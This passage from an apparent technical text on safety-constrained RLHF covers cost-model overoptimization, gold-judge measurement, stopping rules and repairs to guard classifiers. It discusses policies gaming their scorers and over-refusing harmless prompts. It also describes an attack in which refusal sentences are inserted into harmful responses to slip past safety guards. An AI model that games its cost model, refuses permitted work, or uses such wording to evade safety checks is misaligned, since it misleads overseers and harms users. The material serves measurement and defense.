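| CS-RLHF | 5.7% (13 of 230) | 6.2% (56 of 898) |

Among the answers each cost model passed, those from the Safe RLHF policy were harmful about one and a half times as often as those from CS-RLHF, under both the original cost model and the replacement. If each policy had learned to exploit its own cost model, this gap should be larger under the original model. A simpler explanation is that the Safe RLHF policy gave more harmful answers overall. But the original model passed only 8 harmful answers from one policy and 13 from the other, too few to rule out a moderate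 effect, and the doubts about its cut-off apply here too. Because the figures cover only one version of each policy, they also cannot show whether missed harm became more common during training.

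## Measuring how far the score departs from real harm

To see whether missed harm grows during training, a team needs to measure it at many points in the run, using a judge that was not used in training. The usual design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton), which studied reward models. Its method also applies to cost models, although its results do not apply directly.

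### The gold-judge experiment

Tracking a policy closely through training takes more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. This gold model compared pairs of answers and always labeled the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing.

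They then optimized a policy against each small model, separately using PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and keeps whichever of n answers the small model scores highest. Throughout, they recorded both the small model's score and the gold judge's. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

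They plotted both scores against $d$, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL distance of 1.4 and a $d$ of 1.2, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and 2.4.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much noisier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold judge also makes mistakes, and it scored this answer at 0.55, above the sponge.

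### Where the gold score peaks

With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further movement reduces that gain. Both depend on the small reward model and the optimization method. The letters are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$, the multiplier's learning rate $\alpha$ and the cost limit $-d$ in the earlier sections.

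The formulas were fitted to data, and no theory predicts them. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

To find the peak under RL, differentiate and set the slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

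Putting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a gold score of $\beta d^*$ at the peak. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak is at $d \approx 10.3$, a KL distance of about 106, and the gain is about 3.1. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so this gain would be 3.1 standard deviations on their scale. The gain falls back to zero at $d \approx 28$.

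Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula gives 85% of the peak gain at half the peak's distance, but only 61% at twice the distance. The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 to about 403, so a KL limit that worked in one project is a poor guide for another.

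The best-of-n curve reaches its maximum score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. As their size grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly. Under RL, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the peak moved further out and higher.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same data instead of one didn't improve it. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on labels for new answers than on more passes over old ones.

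The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a better position, but it did not exploit the reward model more. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes Gao and colleagues tried, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping.

PPO used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score, so the distance at which best-of-n sampling starts to do damage can't be used as a limit for PPO.

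Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens when developers train a new reward model between rounds, as Safe RLHF does. If $k$ rounds together cover a distance $d$, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

In the example above, three rounds covering a total distance of 10.3 would add about 3.4 to the gain of 3.1. This result is calculated rather than experimental, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time. Similarly, $\log k$ grows more slowly as $k$ increases.

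### What later work has changed

The same survey reports a similar decline at large KL distances for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Researchers have also used the gold-judge design to test fixes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, uses it to test combining several reward models.

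*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection among sampled answers, in which optimizing against a scorer with errors can make true quality rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization selects. A constant error in every reward score does no damage, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

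A constant error in a cost model shifts the limit. If every cost is two points too low, a policy that meets a measured limit of −3 has a true mean cost of −1. A test of a cost model therefore has to check the level of its scores as well as their order.

Two surveys disagree about how large a gap to expect between the score and real harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* claims that stronger optimization systematically pushes a policy into behaviour that the scorer cannot detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the gap as a possibility to measure in each case. The curves vary, which favours the second view.

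*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment, which studied judges that give their verdicts in words on creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on pairs of stories. It labelled data for smaller judges, which then compared new pairs of stories from the policy during training.

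At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave a higher rating to the policy trained with the direct judge. The policy trained with one reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy whose judge was the same model without any judge training was rated 542. Both the peak and the final rating are needed here, because the final rating alone would make training the judge look like wasted effort and the peak alone would hide the decline.

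The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The gold judge agreed with the votes on only 79% of unseen pairs, all written by people, and its accuracy on the policies' later stories is unknown. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different learned judge, the results were inconclusive. A curve from a single gold judge can therefore reflect that judge's preferences as much as the policy's quality.

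### Applying the design to a cost model

A limited search found no published curve of this kind for a harmfulness cost model, though one may exist. Without such a curve, we can't assume that the formulas above describe harm under a cost limit, where the training target changes whenever λ does.

A faithful replication of the experiment would start with a gold judge that labels each answer safe or harmful and ranks pairs of answers by harm. The researchers would train a cost model on those labels, train policies under a limit on the cost model's scores, and record both those scores and the gold judge's. A team that already has a cost model trained on human labels can skip the gold labeling and cost model training, and use the gold judge only to check the cost model's scores.

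A plot of one score against $d$ would be hard to interpret, because two checkpoints at the same distance from the starting policy may behave very differently if λ was 5 on the way to one and 0.1 on the way to the other. Measured cost is no better as a summary, because the multiplier is designed to hold it near the limit. A flat cost curve shows that the multiplier is working, but true harm may still be changing.

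The team should therefore plot four quantities together: mean measured cost, the share of answers the gold judge labels harmful, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and λ.

| Measured cost | Gold-judged harm | Over-refusal | λ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Rises, then falls | Training works as intended |
| Falls | Steady | Rises | High | The policy meets the limit by refusing |
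| Steady, near the limit | Rises | Steady | Low or falling | Missed harm is growing |
| Rises towards the limit | Rises | Steady | Falling | The policy is using harm that the limit allows |

The last two rows have similar entries in the harm column. A stricter limit should help in the last row, where the cost model detects the extra harm but the limit allows it. It may not help at all in the row above, where the cost model doesn't detect the extra harm.

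Each plot needs $d$ or the training step on the horizontal axis, with $d$ measured from the original starting model. The distance in Dai and colleagues' KL penalty is unsuitable because it restarts from zero in every round.

Cost and harm also have different units. A team can compare them by using human-labelled answers from the starting policy to fit a curve that converts a cost score into a probability of harm. The team can then apply this curve to every later version and compare the predicted harm rate with the rate judges find. If the curve predicts that 4% of a later version's answers are harmful and judges find 9%, the score now understates harm by five percentage points. If judges find less harm than predicted, the policy has improved in ways the score does not reflect.

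The team can get a cleaner curve from separate runs with a fixed λ, as in the test for over-refusal. $R - \lambda C$ is then a single score, as in the original experiment, and the team can check whether true harm has a turning point. These runs show how exploitable the two scorers are at a given weight, but the team still needs measurements from the real run, where λ changes.

### The nearest published evidence

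#### Safe RLHF

The plots of λ, mean cost and unified cost scores that Dai and colleagues published include no independent judge of harm. But the researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the finished policies, and the gains of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B were large:

| Judge | Helpfulness gain (Elo) | Harmlessness gain (Elo) | Equivalent win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 364 | 238 | 80% |
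| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 | 82% |

The share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% by the end of training, which counts against severe exploitation on these prompts. If the policy had mainly learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scored low, people should still have found many harmful answers. GPT-4's agreement is some further evidence, since the cost model was not trained on its judgements.

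The result covers only the kinds of prompts in the evaluation set, which were prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Dai and colleagues don't give the set's size in their account of the results. If the rate of 2.45% came from 500 answers, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1.4% to 4.2%, so the fall from 53% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between policies could be.

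If the project's annotators consistently overlooked some kind of harm, both the cost model's training labels and the final evaluation would miss it. A comparison of finished policies also can't show whether harm fell and then rose again within a round.

#### CS-RLHF

Pandit and colleagues gave 120 jailbreak prompts to their own CS-RLHF policy and to a Safe RLHF policy. They judged the answers with the CS-RLHF cost model, which had also supplied the training signal for the CS-RLHF policy. It rated 106 of the CS-RLHF answers safe, against 22 of the Safe RLHF answers.

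Human judges also preferred CS-RLHF, but by a smaller margin. On 1,172 prompts, they found its answer less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF answer less harmful in 455, with 40 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate was 0.595. The two results are compatible, because a win rate measures something different from a share of safe answers, and the prompts were not all jailbreaks. But the first result alone would suggest a much bigger difference than the human judges found.

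The best check is the test on JailbreakBench, where Pandit and colleagues used both people and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group.

| Test | Judge | CS-RLHF answers rated safe | Safe RLHF answers rated safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 jailbreak prompts | CS-RLHF's own cost model | 88% | 18% | 70 points |
| JailbreakBench, 200 prompts | Human judges | 91.5% | 57.0% | 34.5 points |
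| JailbreakBench, 200 prompts | WildGuard | 93.5% | 53.0% | 40.5 points |

The independent judges also rated the CS-RLHF policy as safer, but the difference was about half that measured by its own cost model. The prompts differed too, which may explain some of this discrepancy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer. The Safe RLHF baseline is also somewhat doubtful, given how badly the original cost model performed in these experiments.

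Pandit and colleagues also report a small test that resembles best-of-n optimization with human judges. They generated ten answers for each of 80 prompts and kept the one with the best combination of reward and cost. People rated 76 of the 80 selected CS-RLHF answers safe (95%), and 49 of the 80 selected Safe RLHF answers (61%). In a separate test with single answers to prompts from the researchers' own evaluation data, the rates were 93.6% for CS-RLHF and 64.0% for Safe RLHF. Selection by score made no clear difference to harm as judged by people for either method. This is weak evidence at most, because the margin of error with 80 prompts is around ten points for Safe RLHF and the combined score also rewards helpfulness.

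### Why the training scorer cannot certify the result

Good scores from the cost model show only that the optimization worked. They would look the same if the cost model were badly wrong, so scoring more answers with the same model does not help measure how far its scores depart from real harm.

Selection makes the scores too optimistic even when the errors are random. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which true values follow a bell curve and the measurement adds independent bell-shaped noise. For costs, with a mean true cost of $\mu$ and noise that averages zero, it becomes

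$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true cost} \mid \text{measured cost} = c] = \mu + (c - \mu)\,\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

Suppose true costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The expected true cost is then 9/13, or about 0.69, of the measured cost. An answer measured at −8 has an expected true cost of about −5.5, because noise tends to have lowered the scores of answers that measure very low.

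In this model, random noise alone makes the improvement smaller than it looks, but true harm still falls whenever measured cost falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their gold scores mainly to the policy moving to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. The training scorer can't reveal this second kind of error either, because its scores don't show how its accuracy has changed.

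Training only one of two policies against the judge adds bias to their comparison, because that policy may have learned the judge's mistakes. This bias cannot fully explain the CS-RLHF result, because the original Safe RLHF cost model also rated more of the CS-RLHF policy's answers as safe than answers from the policy trained against it.

Such scores need to be checked against human labels before they count as evidence. In the earlier comparison on 1,000 prompts, people labeled as harmful 6.2% of the CS-RLHF answers that the method's own cost model had passed as safe. At that rate, about seven of the 106 "safe" jailbreak answers would be harmful. The true number could be higher, because jailbreak prompts are harder than the mixed prompts in that comparison.

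### A measurement protocol

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with adversarial prompts, calibration checks and human judgements not used in training. The sample sizes and stopping rule below are a proposal for doing this, not an established standard.

#### Checkpoints and prompts

Before training, the team should set aside three groups of prompts (clearly harmful, clearly harmless and in between) and keep them out of every training set. It should then split each group in half, using one half to monitor the training run and leaving the other unused until it has chosen a final policy.

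Ten checkpoints per round are enough to show a turning point. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced steps were also roughly evenly spaced in $d$. The team should save additional checkpoints when λ reaches a high or a low, because the policy's behaviour may be most extreme soon afterwards. At each checkpoint, it should sample answers to the same prompts at the temperature users will get.

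#### Judges

The team should use two automatic judges rather than one, and neither should share training data or a base model with the cost model, since it may then share the cost model's mistakes. Before relying on the judges, the team should compare their verdicts with human labels on answers from a trained policy, because a judge that does well on the starting policy's answers may do badly after training. People have to decide when the two judges disagree about the direction of a trend.

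Neither judge can later become part of the reward. Once the policy trains against a judge, the team needs a new one.

#### Human labels and sample sizes

People should label answers from several checkpoints, including the first and the last, without knowing which checkpoint each answer comes from. The audit before training provides the starting values. As in that audit, the answers with the lowest cost scores should make up a much larger share of the labeled sample than of the output.

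Here is an invented checkpoint at which the team buys 1,000 labels:

| Cost | Share of all answers | Labelled | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −6 | 20% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| −6 to 0 | 70% | 350 | 21 | 6% |
| Above 0 | 10% | 150 | 90 | 60% |

Weighting each row by its share of all answers gives a harm rate of 0.2 × 4% + 0.7 × 6% + 0.1 × 60% = 11.0%. Of this, 5 percentage points are missed harm.

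Every rate needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well when harmful answers are rare. For a harmful share $\hat p$ among $n$ labelled answers, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}.$$

The CS-RLHF cost model passed 898 answers, of which 56 were harmful. The estimated harmful share is $\hat p = 0.0624$, with an interval from 4.8% to 8.0%.

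In the invented checkpoint, the interval for the lowest band is 2.6% to 6.1%. If the team had picked its 1,000 answers at random, only about 200 would have come from that band, and the interval would have been 2.0% to 7.7%. The overall rate of 11% has a margin of about two points either way, practically the same as with random selection. In this example, the team therefore gets a more precise estimate for the band that matters with almost no loss of overall precision.

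Detecting a change in the harm rate takes more labels than estimating the rate once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in the harmful share of low-cost answers, the team needs about 1,060 independent low-cost answers from each checkpoint. Answers to the same prompt are not independent. With four answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 530 from separate prompts, so adding prompts helps more than adding answers per prompt. Showing that harm is rare also takes a large sample, because finding no harm in 300 answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

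#### When to stop

The team should write down its stopping rule before training, when it has no preferred checkpoint to defend. The rule needs upper limits on judged harm and over-refusal, and a way to detect when training starts to worsen either one. Developers can also build a stopping point into the constraint, but a threshold on measured cost will miss the same harms that the cost model misses.

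At each checkpoint, the team compares judged harm and over-refusal with the best earlier checkpoint. Ten comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of runs. Using $z$ = 2.81 instead of 1.96 lowers that figure to about 5%. If the best earlier checkpoint gave 40 harmful answers to 1,000 monitoring prompts and the current one gives 70, the increase is 3.0 percentage points, with an interval of 0.1 to 5.9 points at $z$ = 2.81. The increase is probably real because the interval excludes zero.

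If measured cost is above the limit, λ is already rising and may correct the problem, so training can continue to the next checkpoint. If measured cost is at or below the limit, nothing in the training loop will respond to the extra harm, and the team should stop training. An increase that passes the 1.96 test but not the 2.81 test is a reason to pause and buy more labels. The same rules apply to over-refusal, except that a rising λ is likely to make it worse.

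After stopping, the team goes back to the best earlier checkpoint and measures it again with the unused prompts and new human labels. The checkpoint's earlier harm rate is probably too low, since the team picked it partly for that low rate. The policy passes only if the upper end of the new interval is below the ceiling. With 12 harmful answers in 1,000, the interval is 0.7% to 2.1%, so the policy would pass with a ceiling of 3% but not 2%. If the policy fails, the team needs new prompts for the next candidate, because a checkpoint could pass by chance if the team kept testing them on the same set.

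## Making the cost model harder to exploit

When a policy fails its final check because the cost model scored its harmful answers as harmless, the team can repair the cost model. Researchers have tried changing its labels, balancing its training data, switching off parts of its network, combining several scorers, and replacing one broad judgement with many narrow ones. A repaired model can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail when a policy is trained against it, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that include this training.

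### Training on safety labels alone

CS-RLHF's cost model learns from 2,500 answers, each labelled safe or unsafe. It doesn't learn from rankings, because Pandit and colleagues believe rankings can push a safe answer's score above zero. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, trained its last six layers and a new output layer, and read the output as a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

The training data includes ordinary harmless answers, harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and harmless answers that contain sensitive terms, such as a lesson on ethical hacking. The last group is meant to reduce false alarms. A cost model that flags every mention of hacking misclassifies these answers, so training pushes it to rely on more than the word itself.

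Pandit and colleagues trained a policy against this cost model with PPO, but they also replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. In the JailbreakBench results given earlier, the new penalty alone lowered the share of harmful answers by 10.5 percentage points, and the new cost model lowered it by another 24. The second drop may not come from leaving out the rankings, because the new cost model also had different data and a different base model. The policy with only the new penalty may also have been trained on badly scaled costs, since Pandit and colleagues may have misread the original model's scores.

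#### Why Safe RLHF found the opposite

When Dai and colleagues tested their loss, a label-only classifier gave a much worse training signal than labels and rankings together.

A likely reason is that labels don't show how harmful an answer is. Suppose one answer gives complete instructions for a crime and another only hints at them. Both are labelled "harmful", and the label loss is lowest when both score as high as possible. If every answer the policy samples for a prompt is harmful, the costs may be nearly equal, which gives PPO little signal to favour the milder answer. Rankings train the cost model to give the milder answer a lower score.

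Converting scores to probabilities shrinks the differences further. Raw scores of 4 and 7 become 98.2% and 99.9%, less than two percentage points apart. CS-RLHF uses such probabilities as its costs, so by this argument it should have done even worse than the classifier Dai and colleagues tried. Its contrast examples, newer base model and large fixed penalty could each explain why it did well anyway.

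Dai and colleagues kept their pipeline and changed the cost signal, so their result is more direct evidence of whether rankings help. The CS-RLHF result shows that a label-only model can work when its data suits the task. Settling the dispute would require training two cost models from the same base on the same answers, one with the ranking term and one without, then training a policy against each and having people judge the policies' answers. Until then, a team that already has rankings should probably keep them, and it can still add contrast examples to its data.

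#### A strict rule about misuse

CS-RLHF labels any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, so an accurate description of a lock's weaknesses could be labeled unsafe even if a locksmith asked for it. A cost model that learned this rule perfectly would penalize that answer, and judges applying the same rule would agree. The measured false-alarm rate therefore excludes some refusals that people with legitimate questions would find unnecessary.

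In two printed examples, the replacement cost model avoids the original's false alarms. A novelist asks about picking a lock, and another user asks about getting information from government databases. The original scored the harmless answers 0.80 and 0.70, while the replacement scored them 0.05 and 0.35. But neither answer helps the user much, so the examples show that the replacement doesn't flag refusals as harmful. A useful answer on the same subjects would be a harder test.

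The overall results are more reassuring. Human experts rated 789 of 842 safe answers from the CS-RLHF policy helpful. In 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, people found the CS-RLHF answer more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times, so the rule doesn't seem to have made the policy refuse every sensitive request. A team whose users include nurses, security engineers or novelists should still relabel a sample of the data under its own rule before adopting this one.

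### Balancing refusals in the training data

A gap in the training data can ruin a policy even when every label is correct. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that OpenAI trained with a reward model whose data included human safety comparisons. The policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set.

Only a third of the harmless training prompts had a refusal among their low-ranked answers. The data as a whole contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

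The researchers then replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 refusals and trained again. The new policy refused about 15% of harmless prompts. This is the clearest case here of a policy exploiting a data gap that better data partly closed. In a method with separate reward and cost models, such examples belong in the reward model's comparisons, where a needless refusal can rank low without anyone labeling it harmful.

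Reducing missed harm requires a different kind of balance in the training data. In the datasets that Feng and colleagues audited, almost every refusal was labeled harmless, so a cost model could use refusal wording as a shortcut for predicting harmlessness. The 5,200 safe responses added to Aegis2, written by the language model Gemma-2-27B, take many forms besides direct refusals, which makes that shortcut less useful.

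Feng and colleagues tested the shortcut by inserting refusal sentences at the start of harmful responses. They counted a failure when a guard had flagged the original response but passed at least one of three edited versions. WildGuard, trained on one of the unbalanced datasets, failed on 37.7% of harmful responses. Two guards trained on Aegis2 data failed on 5.6% and 4.9%. These two guards failed on 5.3% and 3.6% when the inserted sentences were neutral, so the refusal wording itself had little effect on them.

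Nobody has trained the same guard with and without the 5,200 responses, or trained a policy against these guards to see whether the advantage lasts. Aegis2's additions are also all safe, so a scorer cannot learn directly from them that a refusal can contain harm. To teach that, a team needs answers that refuse and then help, labeled "harmful". The partially harmful answers that Dai and colleagues found in their own policies are a natural source, because they show how the policy being trained combines refusal with help.

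### Switching off parts of the network

Feng and colleagues also repaired guards without retraining them. They looked for the attention heads and neurons in each network that produce the shortcut and switched them off permanently. Attention heads move information between words, and the neurons are in the layers between the attention heads.

The method freezes the guard and adds an on–off switch to each part. Training sets the switches so that the parts left on should reproduce the guard's correct verdicts, while the rest, which are discarded, should reproduce its mistakes on harmful responses with refusal wording. Another loss term keeps the number of discarded parts small. The researchers used 300 pairs of a harmful response and a refusal sentence that had fooled the guard. For most guards, they added 150 ordinary examples so that the guard would still recognize genuine refusals.

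Switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the parts in seven guards cut their mean failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. GuardReasoner-1B improved least, from 21.7% to 11.7%. On another dataset, the mean rate fell from 20.35% to 4.14%. The repair was learned only from refusals at the start of a response, but it also worked on refusals in the middle and at the end.

Mean F1 on unedited responses fell only slightly, from 75.26 to 74.96, but the types of error changed. We can calculate how many harmless responses each guard flagged using the published F1 and recall figures and the test's totals of 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless responses.

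| Guard | Harmless responses flagged before | Harmless responses flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 42 | 44 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 79 | 168 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 69 | 72 |

False alarms rose for all seven guards, from an average of 3.7% to 5.8% of harmless responses. Most guards also detected more harm, which kept F1 steady. In a cost model, the extra false alarms would push training towards refusals, so a team using this repair should measure the false-alarm rate again and possibly adjust the limit.

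A policy in training could still find the remaining failures or a different shortcut. The method would also need changes to work on a cost model, which outputs a score instead of a verdict. The team would have to repeat it for every new cost model.

### Combining several cost models

An answer that fools one cost model may not fool another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests this idea on reward models, using cautious ways of combining several scores. For rewards, the cautious choice is the lowest score, or the average minus a term for disagreement. For costs, the signs reverse:

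$$C_{\text{worst}} = \max_i C_i, \qquad C_{\text{unc}} = \bar{C} + \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(C_i - \bar{C}\big)^2.$$

$C_i$ is the score from cost model $i$, $\bar{C}$ is the average of all $k$ scores, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on their disagreement. Copying the original rule without reversing the sign would select the lowest cost, so a harmful answer would need a mistakenly low score from only one model to pass.

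An invented example with three cost models and $\kappa = 0.5$ shows what each rule does:

| Answer | Three costs | Average | Highest | Average plus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −8, −8, −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Useful, harmless answer | −3, −2, −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.7 |
| Harmful answer that fools one model | −7, 2, 2 | −1 | +2 | +8 |
| Harmful answer that fools all three | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
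| Harmless answer on a sensitive subject | −4, −3, 1 | −2 | +1 | +0.3 |

The plain average passes the harmful answer that only one model misjudges, while both cautious rules flag it. But when all three models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the cautious rules miss it too. These rules can also flag a harmless answer because of a single model's mistake, as the bottom row shows.

#### What the reward-model experiments found

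The researchers trained five reward models on the same data, using different random seeds to vary the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the combined scores and measured the results with a larger gold reward model. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

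With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and a penalty that large noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score. Four models worked better than three, but adding a fifth helped little.

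Disagreement between the scores was also a useful warning sign. In PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when training maximized their average, but rose by only about 20% when training penalized disagreement. A team that trains against only one cost model could still plot this variance across several.

#### Shared blind spots and extra refusals

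Ensembles help more with random label flips than with annotators' consistent mistakes, because each model can fit random noise differently. If annotators label every refusal as harmless, all five models can learn that mistake, whatever their seeds.

Suppose each of three cost models misses 20% of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of harmful answers. If half of each model's misses are shared by the other two, all three miss at least 10%, and training would favour those answers. Cost models with different base models and different annotators would probably share fewer mistakes than copies with different seeds, but the experiments did not test this.

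The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high. If each model's errors average zero, are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the highest of three scores will average about 1.7 points above the true cost. With five models, the gap is about 2.3 points, so a useful answer with a true cost of −2 would score slightly above zero on average.

Cost models may agree more about plain refusals than about useful answers on sensitive subjects. If so, the correction raises the cost scores of useful answers more than those of refusals. A limit chosen for a single model may then force extra refusals, so the team should set it again using the combined scores.

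The ensemble experiments involved real policy training and support trying several scorers. However, none of them used a cost model or a cost limit, and the effect of using several scorers on over-refusal in constrained training remains unmeasured.

### Scoring answers with written rules

Rule-based rewards break a broad judgement into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "responds to at least part of the request". A language model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Written rules specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request.

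Mu and colleagues add the result to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

$\phi_i$ is usually the probability of a single statement, or of a combination such as "ideal", and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a harmful request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. They then fitted the weights so that better answers had higher total rewards. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights per type of request. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled answers to improve the grader's instructions.

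Having the grader judge refusal and disallowed content as separate statements makes it harder for refusal wording to hide harm. Suppose the grader gives an answer a 95% chance of containing a refusal and a 90% chance of containing disallowed content. An ideal refusal must contain a refusal and no disallowed content, so the probability that the answer is one, before adjustment for the other categories, is at most 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. This protection still depends on the grader, which may miss harm in an answer that sounds like a refusal.

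Mu and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three kinds of reward and had researchers label the answers without knowing which policy wrote them:

| Reward used in training | Harmless prompts answered | Answers without disallowed content | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.1 |

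F1 here combines the two percentages, and the rule-based policy scores highest because it does well on both. But the policy with no safety training scores higher than the one trained on human comparisons. F1 penalizes over-refusal heavily enough to obscure a difference in safety that could matter more to some developers.

That difference is larger on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 95.2% of the rule-based policy's answers safe, compared with 98.8% for the policy trained on human comparisons and 85.7% for the one trained for helpfulness alone. The rule-based policy therefore gave about two-thirds fewer unsafe answers than the helpfulness-only policy, but about four times as many as the human-comparison policy. The human-comparison policy was the corrected version, which replaced the one that refused everything.

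The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged 43.8% correctly. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more harmless requests. Small models have improved since 2024, so a team should measure its own grader's accuracy on each statement instead of relying on these figures.

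OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used the method since GPT-4 launched and that developers can change a rule without collecting new comparisons. The method suits refusals because people can describe a good refusal in simple statements, but it is less suited to catching dangerous factual errors. Under a cost limit, the rule score would also need a calibrated zero point, which the published method doesn't provide.

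### A scorer that reads the safety policy

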